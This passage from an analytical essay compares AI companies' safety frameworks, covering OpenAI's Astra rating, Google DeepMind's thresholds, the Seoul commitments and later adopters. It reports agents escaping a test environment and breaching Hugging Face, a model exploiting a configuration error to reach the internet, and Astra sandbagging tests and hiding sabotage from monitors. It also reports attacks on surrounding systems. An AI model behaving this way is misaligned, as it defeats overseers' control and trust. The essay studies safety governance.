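That claim could be true, because a somewhat better protected model may add little risk if a rival's unprotected model already gives weapons advice to anyone who asks. But being safer than the least careful developer is not a high standard, and Anthropic had ruled out this kind of argument by leaving rivals' models out of its comparisons. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons also leaves out rivals' later models, because it uses a 2021 baseline. A rival's release therefore cannot stop a model from counting as High, but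 it can reduce the protection OpenAI requires for that model.

The duty to announce the change is the most useful condition because it would let outsiders challenge the decision. However, OpenAI also instructs its Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to disclose that step publicly. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its main announcements about Astra, the first model it rated Critical.

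### From High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, and added safeguards against its misuse for weapons. In December, the company warned that its next models would probably reach High in cybersecurity too, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and a dispute followed over whether the release complied with California's new law.

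On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that takes actions with tools).

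OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and gave its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a public test of building exploits for known flaws, but its training data might have contained the answers. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra took control of the program much more often than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in doing so found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

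This evidence fits the 2025 wording about "many" hardened systems. It does not show that Astra could do the same to *all* software, as the first half of the beta's definition of critical required. Under the beta, a model could also reach critical by devising new kinds of attack from a general goal, and version 2 kept that criterion.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later with several layers of protection:

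- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model itself, so OpenAI also used classifiers and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.
- Only a small group of testers initially received its most advanced cyber abilities.
- Monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions, and could stop a task.

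OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported a weakness in the monitors. They rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes conceal sabotage. OpenAI said these results came mainly from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives some reassurance about ordinary use, but monitoring is meant for cases where a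 model's training has failed.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its framework. For every Critical threshold, version 2 required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some work, continued work that met its new August controls, and then declared the safeguards sufficient. It complied if the August controls count as the specified safeguards, but the framework sets out security requirements only for High models, so outsiders have no written Critical standard to check against. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

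### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives Astra and a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as reasons. In the break-in, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

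The incident exposed a weakness in a framework built mainly around releases. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack, but those safeguards did not apply to the internal test in which the agents were running. The company had focused its internal monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every run that used tools.

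Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, pointed out that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated it. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, answered that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". This is a reason to monitor models before tests show they are dangerous, which OpenAI then began to do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company maintained the changes were part of a general tightening as models improved, and not solely a response to the break-in.

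Under the new system, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short pieces of text it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI required this system during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools.

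OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. This figure does not cover all of OpenAI's computing, so Constantin overstated it by calling it a fifth of the machine. Monitoring still requires a large amount of computing power on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI said the amount varied considerably between tasks.

After the break-in, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It imposed a longer list of restrictions after another escape. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Both halts followed incidents, while test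 results and a capability threshold, the mechanism at the centre of the framework, had prompted only the August pause in work on Astra.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter condition for training by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

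OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the new rules apply at three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. The company monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It also said it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

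The post extends formal review to stages that version 2 covered only partly, but it is vaguer about who must approve a decision. Under the post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, whereas version 2 had the group review every covered release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by then. The company was still assigning Critical ratings. On 5 November it gave one to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released the model to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

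## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that makes the Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It was the third company to publish such a framework, nearly eight months after Anthropic's policy took effect and four days before the Seoul summit. The company planned to discuss the framework at the summit, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that models at the time could not yet pose the risks it covered, and that the company aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. In *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic hoped the company had rushed to publish something before Seoul and would soon share a stronger version. Google DeepMind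 published the next version almost nine months later.

### A common ancestor

Researchers from several of the companies had worked out much of the approach together before any of the companies published a framework. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) urged developers to test models for abilities that could cause, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors included ten from Google DeepMind, two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center.

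"Model evaluation for extreme risks" listed nine dangerous abilities, including carrying out cyberattacks, helping with weapons, manipulating people, developing AI and self-copying. It recommended that developers test whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it was inclined to. It also recommended that they look for early signs of danger in weaker models before a large training run, and delay or pause training if the results were worrying enough. Companies were advised to write internal policies for responding to such results. The paper did not specify how capable a model would have to be to trigger a response, or which safeguards would then be enough.

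The paper and the later frameworks share contributors. Christiano supplied much of the original idea for responsible scaling policies, and the paper's acknowledgements include Evan Hubinger, who helped draft Anthropic's policy. Eight of the paper's authors are credited in Google DeepMind's framework. The framework also links to Shevlane's *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023), a post about the paper, when introducing its own "early warning evaluations".

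The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework, the ARC Evals proposal and British government guidance in a footnote, and thanks METR for its expertise in the acknowledgements. Google DeepMind's testing programme came from its own research, but the company probably took the practice of publishing thresholds and linking them to safeguards from the documents of late 2023.

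### Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, its researchers identify the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm in a particular field. They then define the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm that way.

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework had seven thresholds in four fields. One of the biology thresholds was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Non-experts don't know how to obtain or use many dangerous biological agents, and a model could remove that obstacle by suggesting a plausible attack or giving detailed instructions.

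| Field | A model reaches a threshold if it can: |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Significantly help a non-expert develop a known threat; or significantly help an expert develop a new one |
| Cybersecurity | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations; or enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as on critical infrastructure |
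| Machine learning research | Greatly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of progress in algorithms; or automate it entirely at a fraction of the labour cost |

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind judges each ability separately, as *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* points out.

Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would design the tests to raise an alarm by the time a model had a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach a threshold. Because the interval between tests was as large as this minimum margin, the schedule could leave almost no time to build safeguards unless the company set the alarm earlier. For example, if the threshold were at 60 units of effective compute, the alarm would have to go off by 10. A test at 9.9 units could find nothing, and the next, at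 59.4, would come just before the model became dangerous. With Anthropic's fourfold interval, the second test would come at 39.6 units.

It described the safeguards as two separate ladders. The one for weight security had five steps:

- **Level 0:** ordinary industry controls.
- **Level 1:** limited access to the most valuable models and records of where each model came from.
- **Level 2:** nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights alone, except where the business requires it.
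- **Level 3:** developers can reach the models only through hardened workstations that log their activity.
- **Level 4:** people generally cannot access the weights at all, and specialised hardware protects them even from well-funded attackers.

The lowest deployment level consisted of the usual safety training and filters. At level 1, the company would add safeguards against the dangerous ability in question and periodically red-team them. At level 2, it would set a target for how well the safeguards had to work, and release the model only after a red team had shown that the safeguards met it. Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could use the ability at all, and the company called achieving this an open research problem.

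In May 2024, Google DeepMind had not yet decided which steps belonged to which thresholds and planned to match them later. Readers therefore could not tell what protection a model would need if it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic had published security and release conditions for such a model eight months earlier.

### Three revisions

Google DeepMind filled part of this gap on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, when it released version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported. The new version recommended a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommended level 2 for models that could help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate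 it.

Google DeepMind justified the low security level for weapons by arguing that the people who would benefit most from such a model had few resources and were unlikely to steal it. The argument is weak because a more skilled thief could steal the weights and publish or sell them. In April 2026, the company raised its recommendation to "2+", with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. This was close to the aim Anthropic had set for ASL-3 in 2023.

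Version 2.0 also replaced the deployment ladder with one procedure. When a model reached a misuse threshold, staff would develop safeguards and write a safety case, and a corporate body would have to approve the safety case before general release. The company extended its biology thresholds to all CBRN weapons but removed the separate threshold for helping experts. It dropped the fixed testing intervals and promised to test its most powerful models "regularly".

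The most original addition covered deceptive alignment, which the company defined as the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The 2023 paper had recommended that developers test for such tendencies, but Google DeepMind had left them for future work in its first framework. It now set two exploratory thresholds. A model would reach the first if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that the company couldn't rule out a serious loss of control. The company would then use an automated monitor to check the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses. A model would reach the second if it could undermine control even under such monitoring, and the company had no safeguard for that threshold.

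Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind called this threshold exploratory too. OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction five months earlier, when it removed persuasion from its own framework.

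Version 3.0 required a safety case for models that accelerate AI research, both before release and before large-scale use inside Google. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that internal use might need such checks, and OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in 2026 showed why they matter.

Several of the new threshold definitions were vaguer than the old ones, although *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described the new definitions as sharper. Under the February version, a model reached the main cyber threshold if it cut the cost of a major attack by a factor of about ten. Under the September version, it had to provide enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The September version also removed a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example from the threshold for faster AI research. That threshold no longer covered a model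 that could speed up research, only one that had been used to do so. The company still planned to raise an alarm before that point, but outsiders had fewer specific criteria for checking its judgement.

On 17 April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added two Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm. One covers weaker help with CBRN weapons. The other replaces the first of two deceptive-alignment thresholds. Version 3.1 removed the second, which covered models that can defeat monitoring. Version 3.0 had called its treatment of misalignment "illustrative only", but a model that reaches the new misalignment level must now undergo periodic risk assessments, which also cover risky uses inside Google.

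### Halting, and waiting for others

Each of the first two revisions weakened the company's language on stopping, while its language on other companies changed less straightforwardly.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If other companies lack similar protections |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" | No provision |
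| 2.0 (February 2025) | The response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" | Google DeepMind's own adoption "may depend on" whether they adopt similar protocols |
| 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025 and April 2026) | No explicit hold; the model must meet criteria for acceptable risk | Adoption no longer depends on others in general, but their safeguards can affect decisions about particular models |

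Even the first version of the framework was less firm than Anthropic's 2023 policy. Both companies could respond to an alarm by writing a more precise test, but Google DeepMind did not match Anthropic's general promise to pause or its financial preparations for a pause. It did set a clear goal that no model would reach a threshold without appropriate security. In version 2.0, a hold became only one possible response.

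Versions 3.0 and 3.1 still imply that development should stop if a model fails the criteria, because the risk of developing it further is then not acceptable. The criteria are easy to satisfy, however. For misuse risks, limits on what users can do are required only before external release. Security below the recommended level can count as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

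In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind explained its interest in other companies by calling security a "collective-action problem". If several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief can target the one with the weakest defences, so the others' stronger defences achieve little. This is a good argument for common rules, but a leading company still has good reason to strengthen its security without waiting for others, because when only one developer has a dangerous model, whether anyone can steal one depends on that developer's security.

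Google DeepMind's condition of February 2025 was much looser than Anthropic's emergency exception, since it required only that others had not adopted similar protocols. Google DeepMind removed the condition in September, but it now allows staff to consider whether a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected. If so, a release may add little risk. OpenAI's competitor clause is based on the same reasoning, but Google DeepMind, unlike OpenAI, does not have to announce such a decision. Anthropic moved towards industry-wide recommendations in 2026.

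### Gemini 2.5

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally summarises its safety tests. After criticism, Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April. The card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, and critics said it lacked detail.

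In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers rigorously checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

The delay broke no rule in version 2.0, which did not require the company to publish test results. It is harder to reconcile with Google's 2023 White House promise to report on each significant new model, because the public could already use this one. The "experimental" label also mattered under the framework, because version 2.0 required approval of a safety case only before "general availability", which it defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. Read literally, this allowed Google to release a model as an experiment before anyone approved its safety case, even if the model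 had reached a dangerous threshold. Version 3.0 closed this gap by requiring approval before any external release. Version 3.1 lets the company skip the capability tests for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the risk.

The second episode involved Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version released in August 2025 that uses more computing power for each answer. Google concluded that the model had enough knowledge of some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold for weapons uplift. The company had not established that the model had reached the CCL itself, but it added safeguards as a precaution and released the model, which is how the early-warning system was meant to work.

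Google DeepMind's own staff decide when a model has reached an alert threshold and whether the response is sufficient. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could approve response plans, but the governance section of version 3.1 names none. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, calls the new text an improvement overall but criticises the governance section as thin and finds little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind does now give outsiders more information about its tests, through safety reports on its website that cover its evaluations and safeguards, including one for Gemini 3 Pro.

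## The Bletchley and Seoul summits and the companies that followed

Three companies had published a safety framework when the Seoul summit opened in May 2024. By March 2025, twelve had, according to METR. The British government had asked a handful of companies to publish their safety policies in 2023, and at Seoul the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies to promise to publish a framework by a fixed date.

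### The British request before Bletchley

In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. They published their replies on 27 October. The UK Government's announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's page of replies also includes Inflection AI. These seven had been the first companies to make promises at the White House in July.

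The request covered nine subjects, and the UK government published its own guide to them, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on the same day. Six, including red-teaming and the protection of model weights, came from the White House promises. The government added misuse monitoring, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which it listed first. It said the order did not reflect importance, but described responsible capability scaling as the process that drew on the others.

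Under that heading the government recommended seven practices. A company should:

- assess a model's risks before building and releasing it, and keep monitoring them
- set thresholds for the risk it will accept
- decide in advance which safeguards each threshold requires
- adapt those safeguards to each stage of deployment
- prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready
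- share its assessments with governments and other companies
- assign responsibility internally and let outsiders verify its work

This is close to the proposal that ARC Evals had published a month earlier, and in places it is stricter than Anthropic's policy. The government wanted thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's autonomy test came near that standard, but its vaguer threshold for help with weapons did not. The government also recommended that companies estimate the risk remaining after safeguards, and suggested that they set criteria for accepting it. Simeon Campos had criticised Anthropic for not setting such a limit two days before the guide came out.

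Anthropic's policy was also firmer than the government's guide, because it committed the company to specific protections and to a pause. The government called its guide a "potential menu" and let companies judge which parts applied to them.

In its announcement, the government said that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action, but only Anthropic had published a policy with thresholds and matching safeguards. OpenAI used its reply to announce the framework it would publish in December. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in early 2025. Inflection had still not published one in late 2025.

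Britain had few other ways to influence the companies. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacks both the United States' direct influence over the industry and the European Union's power to shape markets. It organised the first summit but did not regulate the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not yet acted when they wrote.

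### What the companies promised in Seoul

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI alongside the large American companies.

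AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies first reaffirmed eight existing practices, which match the eight White House promises almost point for point. The new material is in eight numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What the companies promised | Similar earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The British guide's advice to assess risks before development and release |
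| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain them, and monitor how close a model is | ARC Evals' "limits"; the British guide's "risk thresholds" |
| III | Explain how they will choose safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights | ARC Evals' "protections" |
| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it | ARC Evals' "response"; OpenAI's limits on release and development by score after mitigation |
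| V | Keep improving their ability to do all this | The British guide's advice to refine thresholds as the science develops |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | The British guide's section on internal accountability |
| VII | Report publicly on their progress, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit | The White House promise to publish reports, with its exception for dangerous results |
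| VIII | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing risks and compliance | ARC Evals' "accountability", in a weaker form |

Paragraph IV also contains the strongest promise. "In the extreme", the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The wording leaves it unclear what a threshold measures. The companies could define theirs by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, or other factors, so the three existing frameworks all qualified. But paragraph IV treats a threshold as a limit on the risk that remains after safeguards. If a company's threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon, a filter may reduce the risk without changing that ability. OpenAI's beta framework, which let refusals lower a model's score, therefore fitted paragraph IV better than Anthropic's policy,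 which did not count refusals when setting a model's level.

The Seoul text also describes paragraphs I to VIII as "approaches" that may evolve, provided the companies explain the changes publicly. It does not make the commitments conditional on what competitors do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added such a condition when it wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on what other companies did, though it could still argue that its approach had evolved.

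Supporters mostly saw the commitments as a beginning. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called them the best possible commitment short of every company adopting a specific scaling policy. It also complained that people sorted companies by whether they had a safety plan and paid almost no attention to what the existing plans contained or whether companies followed them. The Seoul commitments gave companies a reason to adopt a safety plan, whatever it contained.

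### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began, bringing the total to twenty. They were NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). The table combines METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published frameworks, with later information on the companies that revised theirs. METR's *Published company policies* lists the versions of Anthropic's policy. A dash means METR's index shows no revision.

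| Company | Framework | First published | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Version 3.4 (2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Version 2 (April 2025); rewrite announced August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | – |
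| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | – |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By March 2025 | Updated as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework (by April 2026) |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | – |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | – |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | – |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | – |
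| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft by March 2025 | Rewritten as the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (latest June 2026) |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | – |
| IBM | None | – | Had only summarised its existing AI governance by late 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | None for severe risks | – | Had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices by late 2025 |
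| Mistral AI | None | – | Reviewers asked it to publish a full framework in July 2026 |
| Inflection AI | None | – | Nothing by late 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | Nothing by late 2025 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | – | Nothing by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | None | – | Nothing by late 2025 |
| 01.AI | None | – | Nothing by late 2025 |

Of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, ten had published a framework by March 2025, and the other six still had not by the end of that year. Several of the new frameworks came out in the days around the Paris summit, so the deadline probably helped. But it can't be the only reason the companies published, because three of the ten had done so before they signed, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had already been answering similar requests for over a year.

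The commitments set no penalty for companies that missed the deadline and appointed nobody to check compliance. Reid Hoffman, Inflection's co-founder, said at the time of the Seoul summit that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France, but Inflection never appeared in METR's list of published frameworks. The main consequence has been bad publicity. METR lists the missing companies by name, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI developers, placed Mistral last. Companies that published frameworks could attract more criticism than those that did not, because outsiders had a text to hold them to. In August 2025, for example, 60 British parliamentarians complained that Google DeepMind had broken its Seoul commitments.

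### The smaller adopters

Amazon and Microsoft had made the White House promises and answered Donelan's request before they signed in Seoul. Each then published a framework, so by early 2025 both had gone through every stage of the voluntary process. Naver, from South Korea, and G42, from Abu Dhabi, extended the practice beyond the United States and Britain. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, signed the same text but published no framework. At the time of the summit, its chief executive stressed its commitment to releasing its models openly, which would make any promise about weight security hard to apply.

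Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, had different priorities. In Seoul its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the industry's growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias, and urged companies to focus on the risks most likely to cause problems. METR found that Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks both emphasize risks specific to a field or use. Such risks matter to business customers, but ARC Evals had designed the method to address catastrophes.

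NVIDIA, which makes most of its money from chips, joined only in February 2025. An earlier copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the companies without a framework, but METR counted it among the twelve in March. Magic, a much smaller developer, aims to build artificial general intelligence by automating research and programming, so its business plan involves the risk of AI that speeds up its own development.

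The number of frameworks is therefore a poor measure of how much protection they provide. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of all twelve, found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI both signed the Seoul commitments and had published safety frameworks by March 2025. They then revised those frameworks in different directions.

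Meta seemed unlikely to adopt a safety framework. In Seoul its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, talked about the company's latest open model, Llama 3, and about "democratizing access" to AI, but did not mention thresholds or conditions for stopping. Meta also released its models' weights, which made safeguards hard to enforce. It still published its Frontier AI Framework, and OpenAI, which had adopted a framework before Meta did, drew on Meta's for the 2025 version of its own.

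By April 2026 Meta had updated the document and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. It used the new version to test Muse Spark, the successor to its Llama series. Meta says the framework defines threat models, testing methods and thresholds for deployment, which are the main parts of an if-then commitment. It tested the model before and after adding safeguards, as OpenAI had planned to do in its beta. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Meta with more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats, but still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit compliance. The institute also counted Meta among four companies that had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause.

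xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began with a draft. It published a fuller version in August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which covers malicious use and loss of control and promises numerical thresholds. Numbers were what critics of Anthropic's policy had asked for. In the next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company dated 30 December and wrote to comply with California's new law, two of them serve as conditions for deployment:

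- The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- It must be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

Anyone with the test can easily check both limits, but they measure the wrong thing. The biology limit measures how often the safeguards fail, not how dangerous the model is, and it stays at one in 20 whether the answers that get through would help a schoolchild or a virologist. xAI did test its models for dangerous knowledge of virology and laboratory procedure, but it set no thresholds for the results and said only that it planned to add more.

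One in 20 is also a loose limit. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user would have about a 51% chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, but an attacker can also learn from refusals and rephrase. The limit for dishonesty is looser still, since a model that lied 49% of the time under pressure would pass.

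Other parts of the December text are more careful. xAI worked with outside experts to identify the steps at which someone making a biological or chemical weapon would most need help, such as getting around controls on supplies or altering a pathogen's traits. It used filters to block detailed help with those steps. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on its models' ordinary training to refuse criminal requests, because outside tests had found them less capable than a human professional.

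xAI then removed the numbers from the parts of its framework that govern deployment. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, takes much of its language from the European Union's Code of Practice and cites it in footnotes. The framework adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks, requires a full assessment of frontier models at least once a year, and extends the security goal from non-state thieves to insiders and state-backed attackers. xAI also acknowledges that frontier models can already give meaningful help with cyberattacks. The company now promises to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but the passages on that judgement refer to "risk tiers" without specifying where any tier begins.

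The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who considered evidence up to 3 June, had complained that no procedure connected a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. The complaint was slightly unfair to the December text, which called its two limits conditions for deployment but did not specify what would happen if a model failed. The June version makes the connection much clearer but removes the figures that outsiders could have used to check it. xAI made both rewrites in response to legal requirements or to a code designed to help companies meet them, and its framework became more complete but no more precise.

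### Adoption in China

None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework by late 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that five of the seventeen other signatories had not published one either, so the failure was not unique to Chinese companies. But the other twelve had, which is a striking difference even for such small numbers. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, never signed the Seoul commitments.

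Chinese companies made promises at home instead. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess models before release, red-team them and continue testing them afterwards. An update in July 2025 added a promise to strengthen assessments of misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. These promises resemble the White House commitments more than the Seoul ones. The passages Zhang and colleagues quote contain no thresholds or conditions for stopping.

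Organisations outside the big companies took up the if-then structure. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a template for developers. It has two kinds of threshold. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should strengthen its protections and oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or release. A model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework names public tests that developers can use to check for this. The yellow lines work much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds.

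The state has moved in a similar direction through guidance. A national standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. The non-binding framework covers the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, as well as loss of human control. China's binding rules came earlier and deal mainly with other matters. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, they must show, among other things, that the models uphold "core socialist values" and do not discriminate.

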